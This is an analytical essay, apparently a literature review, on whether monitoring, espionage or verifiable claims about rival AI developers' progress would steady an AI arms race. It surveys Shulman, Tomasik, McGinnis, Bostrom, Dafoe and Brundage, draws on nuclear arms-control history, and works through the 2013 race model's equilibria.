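The timing of detection would also matter more than it does for nuclear weapons. If later sanctions could not hurt a government that had completed a secret intelligence explosion, only the fear of being discovered beforehand could deter it. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if it is discovered in time, and the chance of such discovery is *q*. Cheating is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, which means *q* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is ten times the loss, monitors have to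 catch about 91 per cent of violations before they succeed in order to deter cheating. The United States could accept a lower chance of finding any one hidden missile launcher in 1972, because a few extra launchers would have gained the Soviet Union very little.

### Machines as inspectors

Shulman suggested using AI to monitor the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, credit him with the idea that narrower systems, or early forms of AGI, could analyse the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping. Governments might then find it easier to make sure that nobody was developing a more advanced design.

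Intelligence services can record far more conversations than their staff can listen to, so software that understood the recordings would remove an obstacle, though the services would still have to make the recordings. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought surveillance on this scale raised ethical problems and would meet strong political resistance, and they doubted that fear of AGI alone could win support for it.

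Tomasik cites the 2009 paper for the claim that private developers would find it harder to stay hidden as domestic government surveillance improved. A government that watches its own citizens closely might well find an illegal laboratory, but this would do little for a foreign rival who suspected the government of running the laboratory. To reassure the rival, the government would have to share what its surveillance found or let the rival collect its own evidence.

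A commenter on Tomasik's post attributes a different suggestion to "Carl's paper", evidently the one from 2009. States might use lie detection and other advanced kinds of transparency to check that they were keeping an agreement. The commenter was unsure that governments would tolerate this even with the future of the galaxy at stake. Still, the suggestion suits a programme that depends mainly on people, because even without a missile silo to photograph, inspectors can ask the scientists what they are working on.

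The method would have to be very accurate, or inspectors would have to investigate many false positives. A country might have 100,000 AI researchers, ten of whom work on a secret project. If inspectors questioned everyone with a lie detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, it would probably flag all ten, along with about 1,000 people who were telling the truth. This might still be good enough, since identifying just one of the ten would expose the project. But the inspectors would have to investigate some 1,000 people in a foreign country, with the help of a government that may be hiding something. That government could also leave the ten off the list of people to interview.

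In another work, also about minds copied into computers, Shulman suggested a less intrusive arrangement. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought machine intelligences could serve as trustworthy inspectors. A state could give such an inspector unlimited access to its secrets, because the machine would be able to share only information about treaty violations. In principle this avoids the transparency-security trade-off, because the rival learns whether the state has kept its promise, which is capability information, but receives no technique information.

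Each side would first have to make sure that the other had not built a hidden channel into the inspector or trained it to overlook something. The inspector would also have to be ready before the systems it was meant to prevent. If checking a rival's AI research takes an AI as capable as a good researcher, some states may already be able to start an intelligence explosion by the time they have their inspector.

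In the 2011 text, Shulman and Armstrong instead suggested that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers could then use the systems to enforce safety regulations, giving everyone a chance to "go slow" on the steps that followed. Nobody has to consent to this, so it avoids the need to persuade governments to accept inspectors.

But this enforcement begins only after one side has pulled ahead, so it cannot calm the race before then. It may even make the early race fiercer, since the winner also sets the rules for everyone else. A power strong enough to enforce safety rules on every other state would also be well placed to dominate them permanently, as the authors feared.

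### Where spying comes in

The 2011 text mentions espionage once. In explaining why the early nuclear powers tested their bombs years apart, Shulman and Armstrong note that the Soviet Union's 1949 test had benefited from extensive espionage and infiltration of the Manhattan Project. They do not estimate how much time the stolen information saved. Britain, which had taken part in the project openly, did not test a bomb until 1952, which suggests that inside knowledge was not the only factor in how soon a country could test one. Shulman and Armstrong also do not say whether such theft in an AI race would do more good, by preventing a monopoly, or more harm, by making an accident more likely.

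Later in the text, monitoring is described as something a treaty would need to check whether a state is keeping its promise, which is a matter of capability information. The passage refers to monitoring in the territory of "participating states", which suggests that the members have agreed to it. It does not specify whether inspectors, satellites or secret agents would do the monitoring.

Shulman and Armstrong do not claim in the 2011 text that covert spying makes a race more stable. Shulman's summary of the 2009 paper does not mention spying, and neither Tomasik nor Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute such a claim to the 2009 paper. A reader can infer the claim from Shulman and Armstrong's premises. If an AI treaty would be very valuable but needs more information than governments will volunteer, spies might supply some of it.

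That inference depends on two assumptions that Shulman and Armstrong did not defend. Spies would have to report a rival's progress without also passing on its methods, and their government would have to respond to the news with restraint. The 2011 text gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, because it predicts that states that distrust their rivals will push their own research harder, and a report that a rival was close would be unlikely to reduce that distrust.

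The 2011 text also announced a mathematical model of a risky AI race, in which the chance of catastrophe depended on the number of competitors, random variation in their development times, the rate at which they could trade safety for speed, and how strongly each wanted to be the one to develop safe AI. It did not list what the competitors knew about one another as a factor. The 2013 version did consider this, and more information increased the danger, a result described as surprising in the abstract quoted in *AI arms race*.

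### Fake programmes and unclear targets

Shulman also thought that AI might be so destabilizing that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrasted this with Mark Gubrud's argument that automation could make countries more self-reliant, and so make international cooperation considerably more difficult. Both effects are plausible. Automation might weaken trade ties for years before leaders became frightened enough to negotiate.

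James Miller was more sceptical of monitoring itself. In a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*, which he posted under Tomasik's article, an imaginary American president considers proposing that the United States and China monitor each other's AI programmes. The president drops the idea because each country would create a fake programme for the other to watch while the real one continued in secret. He does not expect the CIA to get into the Chinese programme either, because it consists of only 20 software engineers. So he orders his team to proceed quickly.

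In another of Miller's scenarios, the Chinese project is large enough for American spies to find. They report that it will finish a few months before the American one, and the president orders his generals to bomb it. This scenario describes a danger that Shulman and Armstrong's account of verification leaves out. Evidence of a rival's progress may also show where to strike, as with the Soviet launchers in 1961. Miller's scenarios are invented, however, and don't prove anything about how a real president would behave.

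The first story works only if a handful of people can build the decisive system. Many writers of the time took this possibility seriously, but Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that the most advanced research tends to require major investments, which surveillance might detect even if it were less elaborate. AI projects now use large clusters of chips, which supports their point. A state that wanted to deceive inspectors with a fake programme would now have to hide a second computing centre or explain what it was for.

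Even a monitor with complete access would need to know what to look for. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize Goertzel and Pitt's argument that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to define one had failed. The Biological Weapons Convention had a similar problem because it defined violations partly by their purpose. A treaty could use a proxy instead, such as the computing power used in a training run, but then it would miss any dangerous system below the limit.

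Goertzel and Pitt also suspected that governments would not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik" made the possibility obvious to the public and policymakers. Full human-level AGI might follow soon afterwards, while a new kind of arms control treaty would take much longer to negotiate. If they were right, states would go through the most dangerous months without agreed inspections. This is an argument for covert monitoring, which can begin without a treaty, although Sotala and Yampolskiy do not draw this conclusion.

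The comparison with nuclear weapons has since looked less discouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that verifying the two kinds of treaty plausibly involves significantly similar problems. Both treaties have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information and withstand well-resourced adversaries. Verifiers also have to account for dual-use items across a whole country. This assumes that AI research leaves things that can be counted, which the 2011 text did not assume. The main difference in the 2023 report is a political one, that states were likely to accept only less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a fairly low priority for them. Shulman and Armstrong had explained why states should want an AI treaty more than a nuclear one, but by 2023 most states did not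 yet see it that way.

Recent proposals include much of the intrusion predicted in the 2011 text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is key because the parties do not trust each other. *Article IX*, from a draft treaty on AI, would place auditors from an international agency inside selected organizations, including some that used to do AI research and some whose current projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden work. The agency would keep as much sensitive information as possible out of its reports. Shulman had wanted to give a similar job to machines that could report only violations, whereas human auditors would also remember whatever else they saw.

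## How did other writers treat monitoring of rivals between 2010 and 2021?

Most writers on AI races in these years agreed that an AI treaty would be hard to verify, but they disagreed about what to do instead. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted the United States to build safe AI first. By 2020, a large group of researchers was looking for ways developers could prove their restraint.

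### A treaty that nobody could check

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, responded to a proposal by Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, that humanity give up research that might lead to machines it could not control. McGinnis thought that no country was likely to do this alone, so it would take a global agreement and a way to check that everyone kept it. He wrote that verifying a ban on nuclear weapons was already "beyond the capability of international institutions". Tomasik quotes these words but leaves out text before them, which makes them seem to be about AI weapons. McGinnis expected verification to be far harder for AI than for nuclear arms, and he called a verified treaty "a nonstarter", even one limited to AI weapons.

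Like Shulman and Armstrong a year later, McGinnis contrasted the large plants of a bomb programme with AI research, which he thought could be done in a garage or a college. He added that a bomb takes relatively few technologies, whereas many different routes might lead to a machine with general human abilities, so an inspector would not know which to watch. Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath to avoid dangerous AI research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, and that even those who wanted to keep the oath would struggle, because it was hard to predict which discoveries would advance the field. A foreign inspector probably can't identify dangerous research if the scientists doing it can't.

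Garage projects matter less now that the largest projects need so many chips, but the point about many routes still holds. McGinnis's nuclear evidence is weaker. He cited Iran and North Korea, but other governments had known about North Korea's programme for years before its first test in 2006. Their failure to stop it was a failure of enforcement more than of monitoring.

McGinnis proposed that the American government pay for research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. Panels of scientists would choose the projects. If friendly systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help to find defences against other kinds. He trusted the United States with this lead because he thought it gained more than other countries from world peace. A government that did not share his trust would see the research as an American programme to stay ahead.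 The United States could not know it was ahead without finding out how far its rivals had got, so a policy meant to avoid the problem of verification would still need spying or something like it.

### Thinking early

Tomasik cited McGinnis as a reason for pessimism but kept looking for ways to make cooperation work. A friend had warned him that even writing about AI arms races was risky, because governments that took the idea seriously might start racing sooner. Tomasik answered that powerful AI was already familiar from popular films, and that governments could not develop ways to verify restraint in a technology they had not thought about. As part of this answer, he claimed that governments that think decades ahead are less likely to panic. He added that most AI research seemed to be public, so a country would lose little by waiting.

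A government's calm therefore depends partly on what it knows about its rivals. If it can read their papers, it has some idea of what it would lose by delaying. Once they stop publishing, it has to guess, and on Tomasik's reasoning it should become more nervous. Spying might then restore some of the reassurance that publication used to provide.

Tomasik called verification a historical weak point of nuclear arms control. He also quoted Ted Greenwood, who studied military technology and wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue at the time. Greenwood thought one agreement, the SALT II limits on the number of warheads on existing missiles, might have held back a Soviet programme. In 1990 he rated the INF Treaty more highly, but it too had stopped only one application of a known technology.

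If states agree to give up only what they don't want, even perfect monitoring only confirms that they are doing what they would have done anyway. Greenwood's test is hard to apply, though, because what a government wants to build depends partly on what it expects its rivals to build, and verification can change that expectation. In the earlier example, North and South each want to skip their tests only while neither can see what the other is doing.

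Tomasik thought robots and nanotechnology might be better models for AI than nuclear weapons, because states could develop them more secretly. Writers on those technologies had already called for intrusive verification. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in 1997 that nations would have to surrender some sovereignty to permit it. Jürgen Altmann, who worked on military nanotechnology, wanted inspections at any time and any place, much like those the United States had backed away from in the INF talks.

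### What an intelligence service could see

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what existing intelligence agencies could do without a treaty. He thought they were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone expected success soon. He expected them to look harder once respected scientists thought success was close.

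An agency's task is easier if it only wants to track the leading project, because it can concentrate on the few projects with the most resources. To prevent all unauthorized work, it would have to watch a great many small groups and individuals. McGinnis's garage example is therefore a serious objection to a ban but a much weaker one to tracking the leading project, which is all that reassurance requires.

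Bostrom still expected AI research to be difficult to monitor, since it needed little equipment. But capable researchers usually leave traces, such as degrees, papers, conference talks and contacts with colleagues. A project would be harder to detect if it had been secret from the start and used an ordinary software business as cover. Only skilled people reading its code could tell what it was for, and no agency has enough skilled people to read everyone's code. Bostrom thought reliable lie detection would make monitoring much easier.

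He did not assume that the agencies' reports would calm anyone. He expected governments to nationalize a domestic project that seemed close to success, and he thought a powerful state might try to steal or destroy a foreign one.

Bostrom also argued for collaboration, partly because, as Tomasik reports it, competing teams could not share their insights into how to control AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share insights into how to make it more capable either, so rivalry would slow down both safety work and everything else, and he could not say which effect was larger. Both men were discussing information about techniques, and their exchange shows that some of it is much safer to pass on than the rest. A spy who stole only South's safety methods and gave them to North might do some good, but South probably keeps those methods in the same files as its others.

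### Openness in place of spying

If an AI project publishes everything, its rivals have nothing to steal. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered how far this openness could go. A laboratory could install webcams and microphones that were always on, so that outsiders could listen to research discussions and management meetings without planting bugs.

Such a laboratory would reveal its capabilities and its techniques together, but Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about code and science could make the race closer, because projects with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be near the front.

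He gave two reasons why a close race is dangerous. First, it removes the option of pausing, which matters most if some safety work can be done only after the rest of the system is finished. Second, the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each team independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is then about 14 per cent with three teams and about 64 per cent with 20.

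The second reason is that a safe system may be slower than an unsafe one. If it runs a hundred times more slowly, a leader needs a large margin in speed or computing power to use it at all. A spy's report that rivals are months behind would not be enough if one of them could switch on a much faster system when it caught up.

Bostrom wrote that openness about code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten the competition. His doubt about capability makes sense, because the levelling he described happens when projects gain each other's methods, and North does not acquire South's algorithms by learning what South's system can do. The effect of news about South's capabilities depends on how North responds, whereas stolen code helps North regardless.

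He was more favourable to openness about safety measures and goals, and he wanted outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans. Spying from a distance reveals least about goals, as the Americans found when they counted Soviet launchers in 1961. A published plan could fill that gap, but only if outsiders could tell whether the project was following it.

The paper also partly supports Tomasik in the dispute over sharing. Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open in any case, so he thought greater openness would mostly speed up other research. If that is right, rivalry harms the exchange of safety ideas less than he had suggested in 2014.

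Publishing methods would make rivals easier to monitor, though also harder to stay ahead of. When everyone uses the same algorithms, an outsider can judge a project's progress fairly well from its computing power, whereas a small group doing closed research may pull ahead through a discovery that nobody outside can see. But if the world already has enough computing power and lacks only one last idea, open research gives small groups a better chance of finding it, and an agency watching the large computing centres would get no warning if one did.

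### When rivals are likely to cooperate

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe listed six conditions that he conjectured would make international cooperation on AI more likely. He thought AI compared poorly with other fields on four of them.

| Cooperation is more likely when | AI, as Dafoe saw it in 2018 |
|---|---|
| both sides see a strong interest in agreeing and gain little by acting alone | could be good, if they come to see racing as a threat to human survival |
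| they otherwise trust each other | fairly good for China and the West, compared with rivals in other arms races |
| they agree on what counts as compliance | poor |
| compliance is easy to verify, quickly and in public | poor, but new technical methods might help |
| a betrayal would carry little risk, for example because a breakout takes a long time | poor, but new technical methods might help |
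| there is little other temptation to cheat | poor |

The favourable entry for trust looks less justified now, since relations between Washington and Beijing worsened soon afterwards. The entries on compliance and verification matter more for spying. A spy may discover a violation quickly, but a government that relies on her usually can't show the evidence without exposing her. The accused can then deny the violation, and third countries have to decide whom to believe. Satellite pictures are easier to publish, though in 1960 the Americans kept even those secret. Spying also can't settle what counts as compliance if the parties haven't defined it.

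Dafoe proposed an international agency to set safety standards, which would supply the missing definition. He thought this was feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing". A stronger agency could also verify compliance, rule on violations and authorize sanctions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization do in their fields. An even stronger one could enforce the rules itself. In the strongest version, an international body would develop the dangerous technology and have a monopoly on it.

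Even without an agency, states might restrain themselves through norms, which Dafoe described as rough understandings of which observable actions are unacceptable and what sanctions will follow. Better monitoring would let such norms cover more actions.

Dafoe thought the world might eventually need extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down at short notice. He left open the main political problem of whether great powers would ever give up enough power to a global inspection agency. He also asked what arrangements might make them more willing, and how to keep such an agency from becoming tyrannical.

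AI might make that surveillance much easier, as Shulman had suggested. Dafoe listed lie detection, cyber-operations and the analysis of intercepted signals and images among the fields in which AI could become superhuman. Intelligence services use all of these, so each side might see the other more clearly as the race went on. But the front-runner would probably have the best tools first and see its rivals more clearly than they saw it. Dafoe also named advanced lie detection among the technologies that could make a totalitarian government very hard to remove.

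In an appendix on forecasting, he argued that a good sign of progress should appear when the important event has happened or is near, and not otherwise. A sign fails if a developer can produce it without having made the progress. The same test also works for a list of things for spies to look for. The size of a rival's computing centre only partly passes, because it reveals little about purpose or algorithms.

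### What happened when one side held the secret

Dafoe had asked what could be learned from the failed American plans of 1946 to control atomic energy. He returned to the question with the historian Waqar Zaidi in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which examined the years when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed that the two sides open up in stages. Scientists would first exchange basic research. A United Nations inspection system would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and factories. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

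In March 1946, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants went further in a plan for the State Department, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They assumed that inspection was not enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium and other raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. Ownership would also have made inspection simpler, because a uranium mine run by anyone else would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. The later Biological Weapons Convention had no such simple rule.

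The authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. This is a form of equalization, although it works by agreement and keeps the dangerous material in plants that everyone knows about. An equivalent for AI is hard to imagine, because a state that seized a computing centre could copy the systems in it and send them elsewhere.

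Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American plan that June, changed the order of events so that a survey of Soviet resources came first. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway with little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The Soviet reply reversed the order by calling for the destruction of all atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect.

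By then, neither government expected much from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Americans were soon negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union also hoped to learn as much as it could about the American programme. Negotiations over a verification scheme can therefore become a source of intelligence before anyone signs an agreement. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

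Spying had already damaged the prospects of a deal on international control. In February 1946, news reports revealed that Soviet agents had been stealing atomic secrets. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, may have been the reporters' source. American support for international control dropped, and even some scientists became less willing to argue for it. Whatever Moscow had learned about American progress, the exposure of its spies made the US government less willing to cooperate. Anyone who argues that spying can steady a race has to account for this harm, since no intelligence service can be sure that its agents will stay hidden.

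Groves's case also shows how secrecy can suppress accurate information inside a government. He persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the project's secrecy rules stifled the disagreement. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Groves's secrecy also confused American war planners, whose January 1946 plan called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, when the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

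The public was wrong in the other direction. In October 1947, about 60 per cent of Americans in one survey thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. A spy's report could have corrected both errors only if it had reached people outside Groves's circle. This strengthens the lesson of the missile gap, when the service with the most to gain from high estimates kept producing them.

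Zaidi and Dafoe do not treat secrecy as always harmful. They note that it can protect a peaceful gesture that a hostile public would punish, such as President Nixon's first approaches to China. It can also help rivals avoid escalation, as when the United States and the Soviet Union kept quiet about their direct clashes in Korea. A government that learns something alarming through a spy can respond in private, whereas a public inspection report might force it to act.

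Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case. Historians also have less evidence about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, so better verification might not have saved them. Their comparison with AI is mostly discouraging. A state can check a rival's nuclear progress on its own more easily than its AI progress, because nuclear tests and missile deployments are visible. Extra nuclear weapons also lose much of their value once a state can strike back after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. An AI treaty might therefore never reach the stage of the SALT talks, when a few hidden launchers hardly mattered.

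However, they also judged that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. Ignorance on the scale of the missile gap should therefore be less likely, so spies would have fewer exaggerated fears to correct.

### Proving restraint without being spied on

Companies can invite a check on themselves, an option the Soviet Union refused. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors, is about how to make such checks possible. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough for outsiders to test with evidence. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test, but outsiders could check "We tested this system for six months before release" if the company kept the right records.

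The paper was written with several audiences in mind, including customers and governments, but one of its examples was a developer who wants to know whether a competitor is cutting corners. The competitor may want to supply the answer. In the earlier example, if South is level with North and really is running its tests, it gains nothing when North believes it is rushing, because that belief makes North rush too. South would do better to prove that it is being careful, provided the proof does not reveal how its system works.

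*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed ten mechanisms, one of which is precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses. Developers had no common standard for this, so outsiders could make little use of the figures that some published. With a standard, an auditor could compare the capacity of a company's chips with the company's account of how it used them. Suppose South has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 6.9 million hours of permitted work. The remaining 300,000 hours are too few to hide a forbidden training run that needs 5 million, so the auditor could check for such a run without seeing South's code.

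Another mechanism is the audit trail, a log of the steps a company took to design, train and test a system. An auditor could read South's log and tell North only whether the promised tests had taken place. The company would have to make the log hard to rewrite, for instance by publishing a short digital fingerprint of each day's entries. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone changed the entries later, and it reveals nothing about what they say.

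Both methods cover only what a company declares. South could keep 5,000 more chips in a building it never mentions, and its records for the first building would still be accurate. Finding the second building would take satellites, informants or spies. Verifiable claims could therefore replace much of the spying on honest rivals, but they would do little about a breakout. They also depend on the auditor's discretion, and competitors who exchange information about their plans risk violating antitrust law.

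These proposals treat verification as an engineering problem, whereas McGinnis had treated it as a fixed obstacle. Others soon took the same approach to governments. *AI Verification*, Matthew Mittelsteadt's February 2021 brief for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, deals mainly with military AI. Mittelsteadt observed that regulators might set design standards, ban certain weapons or limit the decisions an AI system could take, but would need to verify compliance in every case. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues, including Brundage, argue that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. On that view, better tools could lead governments to accept a treaty they would now reject.

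### Who supported what

The table sorts these writers by their attitude to the four ways in which information about a rival might steady a race.

| | Reassurance | Verification | Warning | Equalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis | ignored it | thought it hopeless | ignored it for rival projects | opposed it and wanted an American lead |
| Tomasik | supported it through early planning | wanted it but called it a weak point | expected surveillance to expose private projects | supported it through weaker nationalism |
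| Bostrom | favoured openness about goals, unsure about capabilities | thought a complete ban hard to police | thought the leading projects could be tracked | feared a closer race |
| *AI Governance* | left it as a question | wanted it but rated AI a hard case | doubted there would be enough time | leaned against it |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | thought secrecy fed fear | thought AI harder to verify than nuclear weapons | noted the surprise of 1949 | described the 1946 version |
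| Brundage and colleagues | supported it | supported it | offered little | ignored it |

No writer in the table argues for covert spying. Those who support monitoring for reassurance or verification mostly mean information that a rival publishes or agrees to provide. Spies can add most by warning of a breakout, because a project planning one will not announce it, but these writers offered least on warning. The hopes for reassurance also assume that learning more about a rival makes a project calmer. Bostrom had particular reason to doubt this, because he had helped build the race model in which more information increased the danger.

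## Does knowing a rival's progress make developers more careful?

Reassurance works only if good news about a rival makes a developer more careful. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more information increased the danger, seems to count against this. Their result is correct for their model, but much of it concerns what teams know about themselves, which they can learn without spying. News about a rival can raise or lower the risk.

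### The 2013 model

The model appeared as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

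A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team loses when a rival builds safe AI first. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

A larger μ means skill matters more compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ is 1, this closes the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and if μ is 2, it closes half the gap.

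Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, each case can be solved in a few lines.

In the first case, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, more than losing, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = μ/(2*e*). If this value is above 1, both teams take every precaution.

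Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability *c* wins with probability *c*/μ, so a strong team has more to lose by reducing safety. Suppose also that each team sets its safety at a fixed fraction *a* of its capability. Its score is then (1 − *a*)*c*, and cutting safety by ε lets it beat a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *a*) higher. The gain from this cut is ε*eac*/((1 − *a*)μ) and the loss is ε*c*/μ. These are equal when *ea* = 1 − *a*, which makes the team's safety *c*/(1 + *e*), again up to a limit of 1.

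If everyone knows everything, the stronger team always wins, and its lead, *g*, determines how careful it can be. When the leader chooses a level of care *s*, the follower can overtake only by going just below *s* − *g*, and overtaking is worth roughly *s* − *g* to it. Standing aside is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the follower stands aside as long as *s* is no more than *g*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *g*/*e*, or 1 if its lead is bigger than *e*.

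All three results agree with the paper's general formulas, which cover any number of teams. The risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all the winners or leads that chance might produce.

| What the two teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(2*e*) | 1 − μ/(2*e*), or 0 if μ is at least 2*e* |
| Their own capability | *c*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) if μ is below 1 + *e*; otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) |
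| Both capabilities | *g*/*e* | 1 − μ/(3*e*) if μ is below *e*; otherwise *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

The paper shows its results as curves. The numbers below are a separate calculation from its formulas, for two teams.

| | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
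| μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

### What a spy would change

Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that the danger increases as teams learn more. The first column describes teams that do not know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. It is a poor description of a company that trains and tests one large system after another.

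A spy tells a team about its rival, so the relevant comparison for espionage is between the last two columns. Public knowledge makes no difference to risk in the first row, adds 8 percentage points in the second, removes 14 in the third and adds 4 in the fourth. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that public information can be safer than private when both μ and enmity are low. They suggested encouraging teams to share more in that situation and to keep their progress secret in the opposite one. The abstract omits this exception, and later summaries have tended to repeat the abstract.

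The mixed pattern is easiest to explain at full enmity. A leader with capability *c* that knows nothing about its rival chooses safety *c*/2. If it knows its lead, it sets its safety equal to that lead. The rival is equally likely to be anywhere below the leader, so the lead also averages *c*/2. Knowing the lead therefore doesn't change average safety over many races, though it can change the risk in any one race enormously. For example, a leader with capability 1.6 that knows nothing about its rival would run a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival is at 0.4, it takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero. If it learns that its rival is at 1.5, the risk rises to 90 per cent.

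In the second row the average gets worse because safety cannot go above 1. A leader with a lead of 1.2 is no safer than one with a lead of 1, so the safety gained from large leads does not make up for the safety lost when leads are small. Lower enmity has the opposite effect. At *e* = 0.5 the leader can choose a safety level of twice its lead, because its rival minds losing less and is slower to challenge it. Public knowledge is then the safer of the two until μ reaches about 1.67.

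All this assumes that both teams know everything and that each knows the other does. Covert spying is usually more lopsided. Suppose one team secretly learns its rival's capability, while the rival acts as if neither team knew the other's. The spying team then picks the highest safety level at which it still wins, or lets its rival win if it prefers that. By the same method as before, the risks in the four rows are 0.63, 0.33, 0.52 and 0.19. (This calculation is not in the paper either.) None of these is higher than the risk without a spy, and two are slightly lower. In these cases, public knowledge adds danger because both teams react to it. Secret spying avoids this as long as the rival doesn't discover it.

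The model leaves out the case where reassurance should help most, when a leader mistakenly believes its rival is close behind. Its teams may lack information, but they know the true range of capabilities and how likely each value is, so they are never wrong on average. Real analysts can be badly wrong, as the Americans were about the missile gap. If a leader at 1.5 wrongly believes that everyone knows its rival is at 1.4, it will choose safety of 0.1 at full enmity. If the rival is really at 0.5, a spy who corrects the mistake cuts the risk from 90 per cent to zero. Correcting a leader who wrongly thought its rival was far behind would do equal harm. The case for reassurance therefore depends on whether real developers tend to overestimate each other, which cannot be determined from the model.

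Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the risks in the last row rise to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.45. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra competitors can lower the risk slightly, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. At μ = 4 the risk falls from about 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

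### The cliff at the finish line

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, which grew partly out of work with Nuño Sempere, attributes the race to the bottom to this feature. In the post's first model, two players divide their resources between safety and capabilities, and whoever spends more on capabilities wins. The losing player can then turn certain defeat into certain victory by moving a tiny amount from safety to capabilities. The added risk of disaster can be made arbitrarily small without making the gain arbitrarily small too, so the move is always worthwhile, and the other player can respond in the same way.

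The post then removes the cliff by letting the chance of winning change smoothly with spending. A player deciding whether to shift resources away from safety can now divide the proportional drop in the chance that its AI is safe by the proportional rise in its chance of winning. It should make the shift only if the result is smaller than the share of expected value it loses if its rival wins instead.

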